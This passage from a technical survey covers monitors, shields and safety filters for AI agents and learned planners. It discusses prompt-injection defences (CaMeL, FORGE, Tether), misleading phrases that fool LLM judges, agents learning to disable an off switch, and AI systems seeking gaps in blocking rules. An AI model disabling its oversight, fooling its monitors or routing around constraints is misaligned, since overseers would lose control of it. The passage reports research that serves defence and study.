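1. **It observes only one run.** The rule must therefore judge each run by itself, without reference to what the program does in other runs.
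2. **It has no information about future steps.** If the run so far breaks the rule, the program might end there, so the monitor has to stop it at once. The rule therefore can't allow a later step to repair a violation.
3. **It has to act after a finite time.** Every run that breaks the rule must therefore have a finite beginning that already breaks it.

Several monitors can work on the same program and together enforce all their rules. A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule than the one its designers care about, but it will then stop some acceptable runs. In the extreme case, it stops every program immediately.

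### Leaks between runs

The rule "no information may leak" concerns more than one run, so it is not a safety property. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that arranges meetings. It may tell colleagues when its user is free but may not reveal why the user is busy.

Suppose the user has the same free hours in two versions of a week. In one, a busy hour is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers colleagues a slot on Tuesday. In the other, that hour is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers Thursday. Each offer is acceptable by itself because the user is free then. But a colleague who knew this pattern could work out from a Tuesday offer that the user had an interview.

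Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor can't detect any leak of this kind if it judges each run separately and never raises a false alarm. A single run has no other run to differ from, so it always complies with the rule, and any alarm about it would be false. A more capable monitor would have the same problem. The team asked nine language models to judge the actions in a similar example. The models approved nearly all the actions individually, but flagged the problem when they could compare the two runs. If the assistant's choices are partly random, even a monitor that compares runs needs many runs to tell a leak from chance.

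In practice, engineers enforce a stricter rule. Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file prevents the file's contents from leaking by message, but it also blocks every harmless message sent after that. A less strict method tracks where the file's contents go and blocks only messages that contain them. It would miss the leak in the calendar example, since the offer of a Tuesday slot contains no confidential data.

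### Promises and deadlines

The rule "every customer eventually gets an answer" is unenforceable for a different reason. However long a customer has waited, the answer could still come at the next step, so no finite run breaks the rule. Schneider describes a standard solution of setting a maximum waiting time. "No customer waits more than an hour" is a safety property, because a monitor with a clock can detect a violation as soon as the hour has passed.

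The monitor may still be unable to enforce it. In 2012, Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguished the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticks of a clock. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time. The monitor can enforce this by counting ticks and blocking logins until enough time has passed.
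- Every request must lead to a delivery within three units of time. If three units have passed without a delivery, the next tick will break the rule, and the monitor can't stop the clock.

Basin and colleagues therefore add a condition to Schneider's. Every violation must come from an action that the monitor can prevent.

The shield on the small water tank couldn't control demand either, but it had a model it could use to calculate when to act early. A monitor without a model can't calculate that.

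### Monitors that change what a program does

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor enforces a rule if the actions it outputs always obey the rule and it leaves unchanged any run that already does. The paper proves that these monitors can enforce every safety property the paper considers and some rules that are not safety properties.

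Suppose the rule is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the program tries to pay, a monitor that can only stop the program must either allow the payment, and risk that the confirmation never comes, or stop a run that might have obeyed the rule. An editing monitor can hold the payment back until the program issues the confirmation, then release both, so no payment goes through without a confirmation.

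This works only if the program can continue while the monitor holds the payment. A language model that pays bills usually waits for the bank's reply before it chooses its next step. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves that monitors that must decide about each irreversible action before it happens, and can't delay it, can enforce only safety properties, even if they can replace one action with another. The ability to edit actions therefore helps most when they are reversible or can wait.

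### The law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, from his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, is narrower than its common summary, which is that a controller must be at least as complex as whatever it controls. People often repeat that summary, so the law may seem to rule out simple monitors altogether.

Imagine a greenhouse where the outdoor temperature can be any whole number from 1 to 9 degrees and the heater can add 0, 3 or 6 degrees. The best the gardener can do is to add 6 degrees when it is 1 to 3 degrees outside, 3 degrees when it is 4 to 6, and nothing when it is warmer. The temperature indoors is then always 7, 8 or 9 degrees. With nine disturbances and three responses, at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes remain. In general,

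number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

This assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The greenhouse meets this condition because, at any given heater setting, different outdoor temperatures produce different indoor temperatures.

A veto doesn't meet that condition, because when a monitor blocks a payment, no payment happens, whatever the amount or recipient would have been. A monitor with two responses, "allow" and "block", can therefore keep a planner with a million possible actions within a rule. The law doesn't imply that the monitor needs as many responses as the planner has actions, or that it needs to be as intelligent as the planner.

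The law matters more when blocking is not enough. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its filter needs enough different manoeuvres for the situations it may face. Ashby also applied the law to information. A monitor that receives only the name of a tool can't distinguish a permitted email from a forbidden one, so it has to allow both or block both. But the law doesn't cover how difficult it is to tell them apart from the full text, which is the harder problem for many rules about language models.

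### Rules for a language model's tools

A *language-model agent* acts through tools, which are programs for tasks such as sending an email, reading a file or running a command. Developers can place a monitor between the model and its tools, partly to guard against *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

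*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a triggering event, a list of conditions and a response. For example, a bank transfer can trigger a rule that checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or make the language model re-examine its plan.

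One test used an agent that controls a robot and receives household instructions, some of them dangerous, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The rule for pouring lists things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the agent if the target is not on the list. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in some categories. The rules reduced this to zero in all ten categories, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took milliseconds.

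Because Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks, the result is good evidence that the language can express suitable rules, but weaker evidence that people would think of them beforehand. In driving tests, hand-written rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios, while rules written by OpenAI's o1 model prevented them in five. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, says that AgentSpec and similar monitors guarantee safety only for a single step or a short sequence of steps.

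### Tracking where data came from

Sending an email can be harmless or harmful depending on where its address and contents came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses this information in its rules. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The first reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The second has no tools and extracts information from untrusted text. An ordinary program then carries out the plan. It labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels against the rules before each tool call.

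Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and email him the time of a meeting. The plan is to read the channel, have the second model extract the address, and send the email. A malicious post in the channel can't add a step to this plan, because the first model never reads the post. The post might still cause the second model to return the wrong address. But the label marks that address as untrusted, so a rule that requires a trusted recipient blocks the email.

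The same rule blocks the message even when the address is correct, because the label records only where the address came from. This is one way CaMeL makes an agent less useful. Researchers often measure that loss with AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks that can include prompt injections. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks.

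Nikolaou and colleagues found a larger drop in task completion when they ran CaMeL with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Without any attacks, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 tasks, the rules let the plan run but it did not do what the user had asked, and in at least 17 the rules blocked the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the drop will shrink as models get better at planning. Better models should produce fewer faulty plans, but a strict rule may still block a good one.

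A monitor that can see the complete plan can also enforce some rules about future steps. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks every path through the plan before any tool runs, so it can reject a plan that opens a security incident ticket but never resolves or escalates it. Schneider's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only monitors that have no information about future steps. In a test with seven such rules for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL could not easily express. The check also shows only that the plan includes the required step, and the tool may still fail when the agent uses it.

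*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible approach that doesn't require a plan. Its monitor, FORGE, records which earlier messages and tool results could have influenced each action. One rule blocks any email to an outsider that depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data, even through many intermediate steps. The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor's records are accurate, which are similar to two of the conditions for a shield.

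On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced successful attacks on an agent based on GPT-4o from 14.1% to 0.9%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter set of rules reduced successful attacks slightly further, to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of the tasks.

But rules can also make an agent more useful. In simulated customer service for an airline, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5%. When it blocked an action that broke the airline's policy, it returned the reason, and the agent could often correct its mistake. These rules described what the agent was supposed to do anyway, whereas the AgentDojo rules also excluded some legitimate ways of doing a task.

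### Tether

The strongest results so far come from Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for agents that write software and run commands. A short command can start a program that reads and changes many files, so reading the command may not be enough to tell what it will do. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records what the command does, translates this into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the rules. It then either makes the changes permanent or discards them.

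Suppose an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but must keep the company's inventory private. Tether labels the inventory as sensitive and the report as public, so it allows the agent to upload the report. If the agent then copies the inventory into the report file, the label moves with the data. When the agent repeats the same upload command, Tether blocks it.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved, for example, that secret data can't reach an outside computer through any sequence of allowed actions. This proof assumes that Tether correctly translates what each command does. The team could not prove this, so they tested the translation on many generated commands and fixed the errors they found.

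In tests on two software benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 50 of those 74 runs, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to. In another 17, it had run a command, such as a search through every file, that opened secret files whether or not the agent needed their contents. Tether had to treat the agent as having read them.

These figures cover only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. The team also refined the rules using benchmark runs, so Tether might do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Even so, blocking every attack with so few false alarms is a considerable improvement on the trade-offs reported for CaMeL and FORGE, although the benchmarks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable.

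Tether is fixed but only partly simple. Its policy has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions, and each task needs its own labels. Its guarantee also depends on the operating system and the software that traces commands. Ray shows why it helps to limit the language for writing rules. If rules can use two counters that go both up and down, no program can determine in every case whether a set of rules would ever block anything. A program can always determine this for a more restricted language, which can still express spending limits and withdrawn permissions.

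### Payments, files and misleading statements

The table sorts some rules that a person might want to set for an agent.

| Rule | What the monitor needs | Can a fixed monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay more than 100 euros at once | The amount of each payment | Yes |
| Never pay more than 100 euros a day | A running total and a reliable clock | Yes |
| Never send this file outside | Labels that follow the file's contents | Yes, with some false alarms |
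| Never let a message reveal anything about the file | A comparison between runs | Only by enforcing a stricter rule |
| Answer every customer within a day | A way to answer customers itself | Not by blocking actions alone |
| Never mislead the user | A judgement about meaning and truth | Only as well as it can judge |

The payment limit is about as easy to enforce as a rule can be, because the request to the bank includes the amount and the monitor can compare it with 100 euros without knowing the agent's reasons. If every payment goes through the monitor, the agent's intelligence doesn't affect whether the limit holds. The limit may still be a poor proxy for what the user cares about, since an agent can waste 90 euros.

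The rule about the file is harder to enforce because the file's contents can move. The monitor has to track them through copies and edits, and it often can't determine whether a new file contains any of the old data. Tether treats the new file as containing old data if the same program read the old file before writing the new one. This causes false alarms, but the monitor doesn't have to interpret the text.

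A monitor can't enforce the rule against misleading the user without interpretation. It would have to work out what a message means, whether it is true, and what the user will conclude from it. Even if "The flight is on time" is true, it may mislead a user who has asked about a different flight, or who needs to know that the airport is closed. Most of the systems above also check only tool calls, but an agent can mislead someone in an ordinary reply. In Palumbo and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the few attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check.

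A simple monitor could block misleading messages if a perfectly reliable judge identified them, so the main obstacle here is the lack of such a judge, not Schneider's theorem. Ray makes this point about a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. Checking the recipient against a list is easy, but deciding whether a text contains personal data requires a judge that can make mistakes. That judge becomes about as complex as the language model it is checking, although the mechanism that enforces its verdict stays simple.

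### Using a language model as the judge

Ray had small language models act as judges, approving or blocking another model's tool calls in 949 AgentDojo runs with attacks. Without a judge, 45 attacks succeeded. One judge reduced that to 4, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Another judge blocked 12% of calls and hardly affected task completion, but 30 attacks still succeeded, a reduction that could be due to chance. In a separate test, adding a short misleading phrase to the text made 8 of 11 judges miss significantly more violations.

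A larger model is not necessarily a better judge. Ray compared 23 models and found that their ability to tell attackers' goals from users' requests did not rise steadily with size. Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with the automatic approval system in Claude Code, a programming agent, using the model Claude Sonnet 5. On the same runs, the approval system caught 91.6% of attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. Given Tether's rules in writing, it caught 89.2% of attacks and wrongly blocked 3.5% of harmless runs, a lower false-alarm rate than Tether's. But it sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run, so no test can establish what it will do in every case.

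The comparison also favours Tether because it includes only attacks that Tether can trace. Among the other runs that the team could replay, 28% in one benchmark and 22% in the other required a judgement about content, such as whether a change to code that the agent had permission to edit was harmful. Labels can't distinguish a harmful change from a useful one, whereas a language model might notice the harm.

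Developers can require both the fixed monitor and the judge to approve each action. The judge can then block more actions but can't permit anything that the fixed rules forbid. The payment limit therefore holds even when the judge is wrong, but protection against misleading statements depends entirely on the judge.

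## What does a policy learn when it is trained behind a filter?

The proofs for shields and braking filters hold regardless of what the planner has learned. But engineers often leave the filter on during training, which affects what the planner learns. A child who rides a bicycle with stabilisers learns to pedal and steer but may not learn to balance, because leaning too far has no consequences. Similarly, a planner might not learn to avoid mistakes that a filter always corrects.

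A planner might also learn to avoid being corrected, either by acting safely or by disabling the filter.

### Chosen and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out which of these lessons to expect from different training methods. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the machine carries out whatever action the policy picks. They add a rule, P(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the machine carries out action a in state s under policy π. The rule can describe a braking filter, a person with an off switch, or a worn motor that sometimes fails to respond. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) adds that the planner bases each decision on the state and doesn't observe the result of the modification.

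Langlois and Everitt prove that several training methods can lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions, even though they all lead to the same best policy in an ordinary decision process.

Suppose a hotel robot earns a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel to the end of a corridor. A supervisor stops it halfway along in half of its runs, and a stopped run earns nothing. The robot can first press a button that disables the off switch, but the detour subtracts 2 from its reward. Going straight earns 5 on average, while pressing the button first earns 8.

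Some methods compare whole policies by the total reward they collect. Evolution strategies, for example, try slightly different policies and move towards those that earn more. A robot trained this way will learn to press the button.

*Q-learning* instead keeps a score Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The score estimates the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step, the method updates the score of the action that the machine carried out:

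Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α sets how far the score moves, and the maximum is over the actions a′ in the next state. When the supervisor stops the robot, the update applies to "stop", whose score is 0. The score of "go on" changes only when the robot goes on, so it approaches 10. Updates to earlier steps then use the highest score at the halfway point, which is also 10. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values the straight route at 10 and the detour at 8, so the robot leaves the button alone.

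In general, Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nothing modified the planner's actions. Orseau and Armstrong showed this for interruptions in 2016, and Langlois and Everitt extended the result to any modification.

A related method, *Sarsa*, uses the score of a single next action instead of the maximum. If the trainer uses the action the machine carried out, the halfway point is worth 5 and the robot learns to press the button. If the trainer uses an action drawn from the policy, the result is the same as in Q-learning. Both versions learn about the policy they are currently following, which is evidence against an earlier hypothesis that learning this way makes a planner respond to interruptions.

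### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in two small grid worlds adapted from a 2017 set by Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the planner on its way to a goal unless the planner first disables its off switch. In the other, there is a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many later moves random, so the goal is harder to reach. A well-behaved planner would leave both the switch and the whisky alone.

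| Training method | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, next action drawn from the policy | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, next action as carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Each method got one world right and the other wrong. In both worlds, something replaces the planner's chosen action, either the supervisor or the effects of the whisky. Q-learning doesn't account for the replacement, so the planner leaves the switch alone but also values the whisky as if the planner could still walk straight afterwards. Evolution strategies do account for it, so the planner avoids the whisky but disables the switch. People want a planner to disregard the supervisor but allow for the drink, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of replacement.

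Designers can treat the two cases differently by choosing which action to record. If the hotel robot's log shows "go on" even when the supervisor stopped it, Q-learning will learn that going on earns only 5 on average, because the supervisor has become part of the environment. Designers could therefore record the chosen action for the whisky and the executed action for the off switch. This works only if the modification depends on what the policy does in the present state, not on the rest of the policy. In a third test, where a supervisor simulated the policy before letting it act, the methods again differed in how far they took the oversight into account.

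Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers could deliberately use such blind spots to make planners easier to control. A planner that does not account for its filter has no reason to disable it. But it may keep choosing forbidden actions, so the filter has to stay on.

The proof for Q-learning also requires the machine to carry out every action in every state again and again. The hotel supervisor allows this by stopping only half of the runs. If a shield always blocks an action, the machine never carries it out, so the action's score stays at its starting value or, in a neural network, is extrapolated from other experience.

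### Playing Snake behind a shield

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network with Q-learning to play Snake against another program. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. The shield calculated the risk of a collision within the next few moves and blocked moves that were too risky.

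A planner without a shield loses 100 points when it loses a game, so it learns from its collisions, but a planner behind a strict shield gets no such feedback on the moves the shield blocks. The team therefore also tried shields that subtracted 100 points for every blocked move. After training, each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
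|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no feedback | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

The policy trained without feedback on blocked moves did not learn the safety rule. Penalties helped, but the policy trained without a shield still did best when playing without one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a penalty for a move that might cause a collision later is harder to learn from than a penalty for the collision itself. The table reports only one policy for each kind of training, so some smaller differences may be due to chance.

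With the shield on, all four policies won about equally often, so testing the complete system would not have shown which of them had learned the rule.

Training behind a shield can still help a planner if the shield stays on afterward. In an earlier experiment with a simpler Q-learning program, the team left the shield on during testing. The program trained behind the shield won 96 of 100 games, and the one trained without it won 54.

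### Docking a spacecraft

In the largest study of dependence on a filter, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 planners, ten in each of 88 configurations. Each of the ten had a different random seed, a starting number that determines the chance events in training. Earlier studies had often reported a single seed, which can make a method look much better or worse than it is.

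The planners learned to keep a pendulum upright or to dock a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. A filter enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres from the target to about 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. The team tested every trained planner 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

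The table shows the results for PPO, a widely used method that adjusts a policy directly according to the rewards it earns. The filter was a Simplex filter that simulated its backup controller. Some planners lost a little reward whenever the filter intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
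| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 | 137 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 | 108 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 | 153 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.001 |

In two dimensions, the spacecraft's success rate fell from 0.92 to 0.34 when the team removed the filter. An average run without it lasted 176 steps, and the spacecraft broke the speed limit in about 148 of them. Training with penalties reduced the drop but did not prevent it. In three dimensions, planners trained with penalties needed the filter about once in 1,000 runs and did just as well without it. The pendulum planners in the table had also learned not to need a filter.

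A policy can depend on its filter even if its success rate barely drops without it, because a spacecraft can exceed the speed limit most of the way and still dock if it slows down at the end. In three dimensions without penalties, removing the filter lowered the success rate only from 0.50 to 0.44, but the unfiltered spacecraft exceeded the speed limit in about 152 of 215 steps.

The planners probably relied on the filter because doing so didn't reduce their reward. The hotel robot lost reward when the supervisor stopped it, so training to maximise reward taught it to avoid being stopped. The spacecraft had no such penalty, so it could approach too fast and let the filter brake, which was a good way to dock. Its runs in two dimensions averaged about 480 steps, compared with about 710 for planners trained without a filter but with a penalty for speeding.

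Penalizing interventions gives the planner an incentive to do what the filter enforces. But a planner could reduce interventions either by flying safely or by disabling the filter. These spacecraft had no way to disable it, but a planner that could might learn to do what the hotel robot did.

The type of filter also mattered. With one barrier filter, which corrects the planner earlier and more gently than a Simplex filter, success in unpenalised two-dimensional docking fell from 0.96 to 0.23. Another barrier filter stopped planners from learning three-dimensional docking at all. Hamilton and colleagues prefer Simplex filters for training because they intervene only at the last moment, so the planner can try more actions.

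In another configuration, the training data recorded the filter's action instead of the planner's whenever the filter intervened. This worked badly with PPO. Pendulum planners trained this way kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the filter, which intervened about 28 times, but failed after an average of 65 steps without it. The docking planners almost never docked.

Planners trained without a filter, but with a penalty for breaking the speed limit, were consistently among the best. In two dimensions, one set of ten such planners succeeded in 91% of tests with a filter and 93% of tests without one. This training can involve repeated crashes, so it is feasible in simulation but not on a real spacecraft.

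The team trained four sets of ten planners in this way, and the sets' success rates without a filter ranged from 0.68 to 0.93. This variation matters less for the drop from 0.92 to 0.34, which compares the same planners with and without the filter. Within a set, some planners came to need the filter while others trained with the same settings did not. Planners trained with a second learning method, SAC, almost never docked, so their docking results give little evidence about dependence.

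### Removing a shield gradually

Carr and colleagues tried phasing out the shields they tested in six grid worlds. After 1,000 episodes, they applied the shield with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. Whenever it was off, the planner could take a forbidden action and experience the result.

| Shield during training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
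| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

Gradually removing the filter almost eliminated the policy's dependence on it, but led to 27 violations during training. That many violations do little harm in a simulation, but could be far too many for a real vehicle.

In the grid worlds, even the planners that lost their shield suddenly broke the rule less often after training than those that had never had one. Rewards there were so rare that unshielded planners often learned little, whereas shielded planners survived long enough to find the goal. In Snake, the planner that had never had a shield did best when run without one. Training behind a filter can therefore make a planner safer or less safe once the filter is removed, depending on whether the filter mainly helps the planner learn the task or mainly hides the danger.

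### A theorem about filters that stay on

Engineers who intend to leave the filter on permanently need to know whether it limits how well the planner can do its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce final performance.

Write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter sends to the machine when the planner chooses a in state s. The theorem concerns a perfect filter, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe if all its possible outcomes lie in the largest safe set. The main step of the proof is that, in every state,

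max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a)

The left side is the best the planner can do by choosing any action and letting the filter change it. The right side is the best it could do by choosing only safe actions. They are equal because the filter produces only safe actions and can produce every safe action. Because this holds in every state, the best policy for the filtered system, combined with the filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never takes an unsafe action.

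Suppose a car near a wall can accelerate, coast or brake. Leaving aside the danger, these actions earn the planner rewards of 10, 7 and 4, and only accelerating is unsafe. If the filter replaces accelerating with braking, the rewards become 4, 7 and 4, so the planner learns to coast, which is the best safe action.

If the filter instead replaces accelerating with the most similar safe action, coasting, the choices earn 7, 7 and 4. Choosing to accelerate now earns as much as choosing to coast, so the planner may learn either. The theorem holds in both cases because the car coasts either way. But if someone removes the filter, a planner that learned to accelerate will drive into the wall. The theorem is therefore compatible with the dependence on the filter that Hamilton and colleagues found.

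It rests on several assumptions:

- Every training run starts in the safe set.
- The environment and the reward function don't change over time, and rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists and stays the same.
- The learning method would find the best policy in an ordinary decision process, and it explores enough behind the filter.
- The same filter stays on when the planner is in use.

The perfect filter is the hardest of these to achieve. If a cautious filter also blocked coasting, the planner could earn only 4. Filters for complicated machines are often too cautious in this way, which reduces what the planner can earn. The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning takes.

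Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. A small car had to either reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, or drive fast along a circle inside a square of walls. One filter used a neural network's estimate of whether an action was safe. The other simulated up to 100 steps of a learned backup policy to check whether the car could still stop safely.

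With the simulation-based filter, the car never broke the safety rule during training, in either task, with any of the five seeds. The filter that used a neural estimate allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred under two methods without filters. Both filtered systems earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the circle, the car with the simulation-based filter also learned faster and reached a higher final return. An unfiltered car, Oh and colleagues suggest, often hits the wall because it is rewarded for speed, whereas a filtered car keeps collecting useful experience.

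These results show that a filter need not hold a planner back. They don't show how the trained policies would drive without it.

### Training a robot through a learned filter

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a humanoid robot with 29 joints. In its filter, one neural network estimates the worst harm that could follow from an action, and another changes the planner's action just enough to avoid that harm. If no action seems safe, the filter looks for the least harmful one. The planner trains with this filter in place, and its reward includes no penalty for entering the area the robot must avoid.

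In 4,096 simulated walks, the robot had to follow commands while keeping out of an area that represented a person. The filtered robot stayed out in 99.95% of walks, compared with 80.37% for a planner without a filter, and earned 97% as much reward. A simpler barrier filter could match this safety rate but earned less reward. In a harder test, a push at the start often made it impossible to stay both upright and clear of the area. The filtered robot stayed clear in 85% of runs, compared with 22% without a filter, partly by falling away from the person.

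The team also tested a planner that trained without the filter and then had to use it. In the circle task, the average return fell from 19.20 to 8.96 and the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 98.4%, because the planner had not adapted to the filter's corrections. When the team instead froze a finished filter and trained a new planner through it, the average return was 18.46 and every run was safe. A fixed filter can therefore work with more than one planner, but each planner should train with it.

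Zhang and colleagues cite Oh and colleagues' theorem as the reason to expect good performance, but they note that a learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so it has no formal guarantee. The tests on a physical robot were demonstrations without safety statistics.

### Safe systems with unsafe policies

A filtered system can thus be safe even if the policy inside it has not learned to act safely. This does no harm while the filter works, but if the filter fails, the system lacks the second layer of protection that a planner that had learned the rule would provide.

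Suppose a filter misses one dangerous action in 1,000, and its misses are unrelated to what the planner has learned. A careful planner that chooses a dangerous action on one trip in 100 will have an accident about once in 100,000 trips. With the same filter, a planner that relies on it and chooses a dangerous action on every trip will have an accident about once in 1,000 trips. The three-dimensional docking planners differed far more, needing about 153 corrections in every run without penalties and about one correction in 1,000 runs with them.

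The number of interventions is therefore better evidence of what a policy has learned than the system's safety record is. Engineers can also switch the filter off in a simulator, as Hamilton and colleagues did, and count how often the policy breaks the rule. Like the filter itself, both measures cover only the violations that the rule describes.

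## Do more capable models get around fixed constraints more often?

A planner that loses reward when a rule stops it has a reason to look for gaps in the rule, unlike the docking planners, which were not penalised. A more capable planner should be better at finding those gaps. Since 2022, researchers have tested this on models of different sizes and generations, with more mixed results than the theory suggests.

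### Blocking one plan at a time

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tidies files and tells jokes. When its programmers make it more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so they penalise that. It then considers cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the official list, it considers inventing a new one. They penalise all drugs that the AI gives by force, and it considers building a separate machine to do the job, then paying people to do it, then running an advertising campaign. Each penalty covers the options the AI has at the time, and the problem returns when the AI becomes capable enough to find new ones.

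The argument has three preconditions:

- **The planner searches for whatever achieves its goal.** When a rule blocks one plan, the search can then find another that serves the same goal.
- **The situation is too complicated for anyone to list every similar plan.** In noughts and crosses, a program that may not play in the centre can't find a square that is almost the centre, because there are only nine squares.
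- **The goal doesn't fully capture what people want.** A chess program with the correct definition of checkmate needs no such patches, even though nobody can list all the good moves.

The small water tank doesn't meet the second precondition, because engineers can check every case. A policy trained to empty the tank may keep the water as low as the shield allows, but if the shield's model is right, a better search still won't find a permitted plan that empties it. A planner always has a next-best plan, and the argument applies only if that plan does similar harm.

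Yudkowsky concludes that designers should list what an AI may do instead of what it may not. The AgentSpec rule for pouring water does this by listing the things that may get wet and blocking pouring on anything else. A list of permitted actions blocks a drug that the designers didn't foresee, but it also blocks useful actions that they didn't think to include.

In a comment, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees that maximising a goal while adding penalties for bad solutions “looks totally doomed”, so he expects sensible developers to choose other designs. Today's language models don't maximise an explicit goal, but developers still train them on flawed rewards and often fix the flaws one at a time as models exploit them.

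### A reward that leaves something out

A reward can also cause harm without a loophole if it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. The site's real value to its designers is the sum of four scores, for advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and space are limited, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement.

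Suppose the site starts with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being, and the system steadily increases its reward.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first changes help because the site had neglected revenue and engagement. After the halfway point, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each gain in reward. A weak system that stopped halfway would have served the designers better than one that found the maximum reward.

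Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version for any fixed reward that omits at least one valued quantity. Choose any level of real value, however low. If an omitted quantity can fall far enough, complete optimisation of the reward ends below that level. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- More of each quantity is better, and raising any of them uses up a shared resource.
- Moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than any chosen level. (Mathematically, the set of possible states above each level is compact.)
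- The system keeps optimising until it reaches the highest possible reward, or raises the reward without limit.

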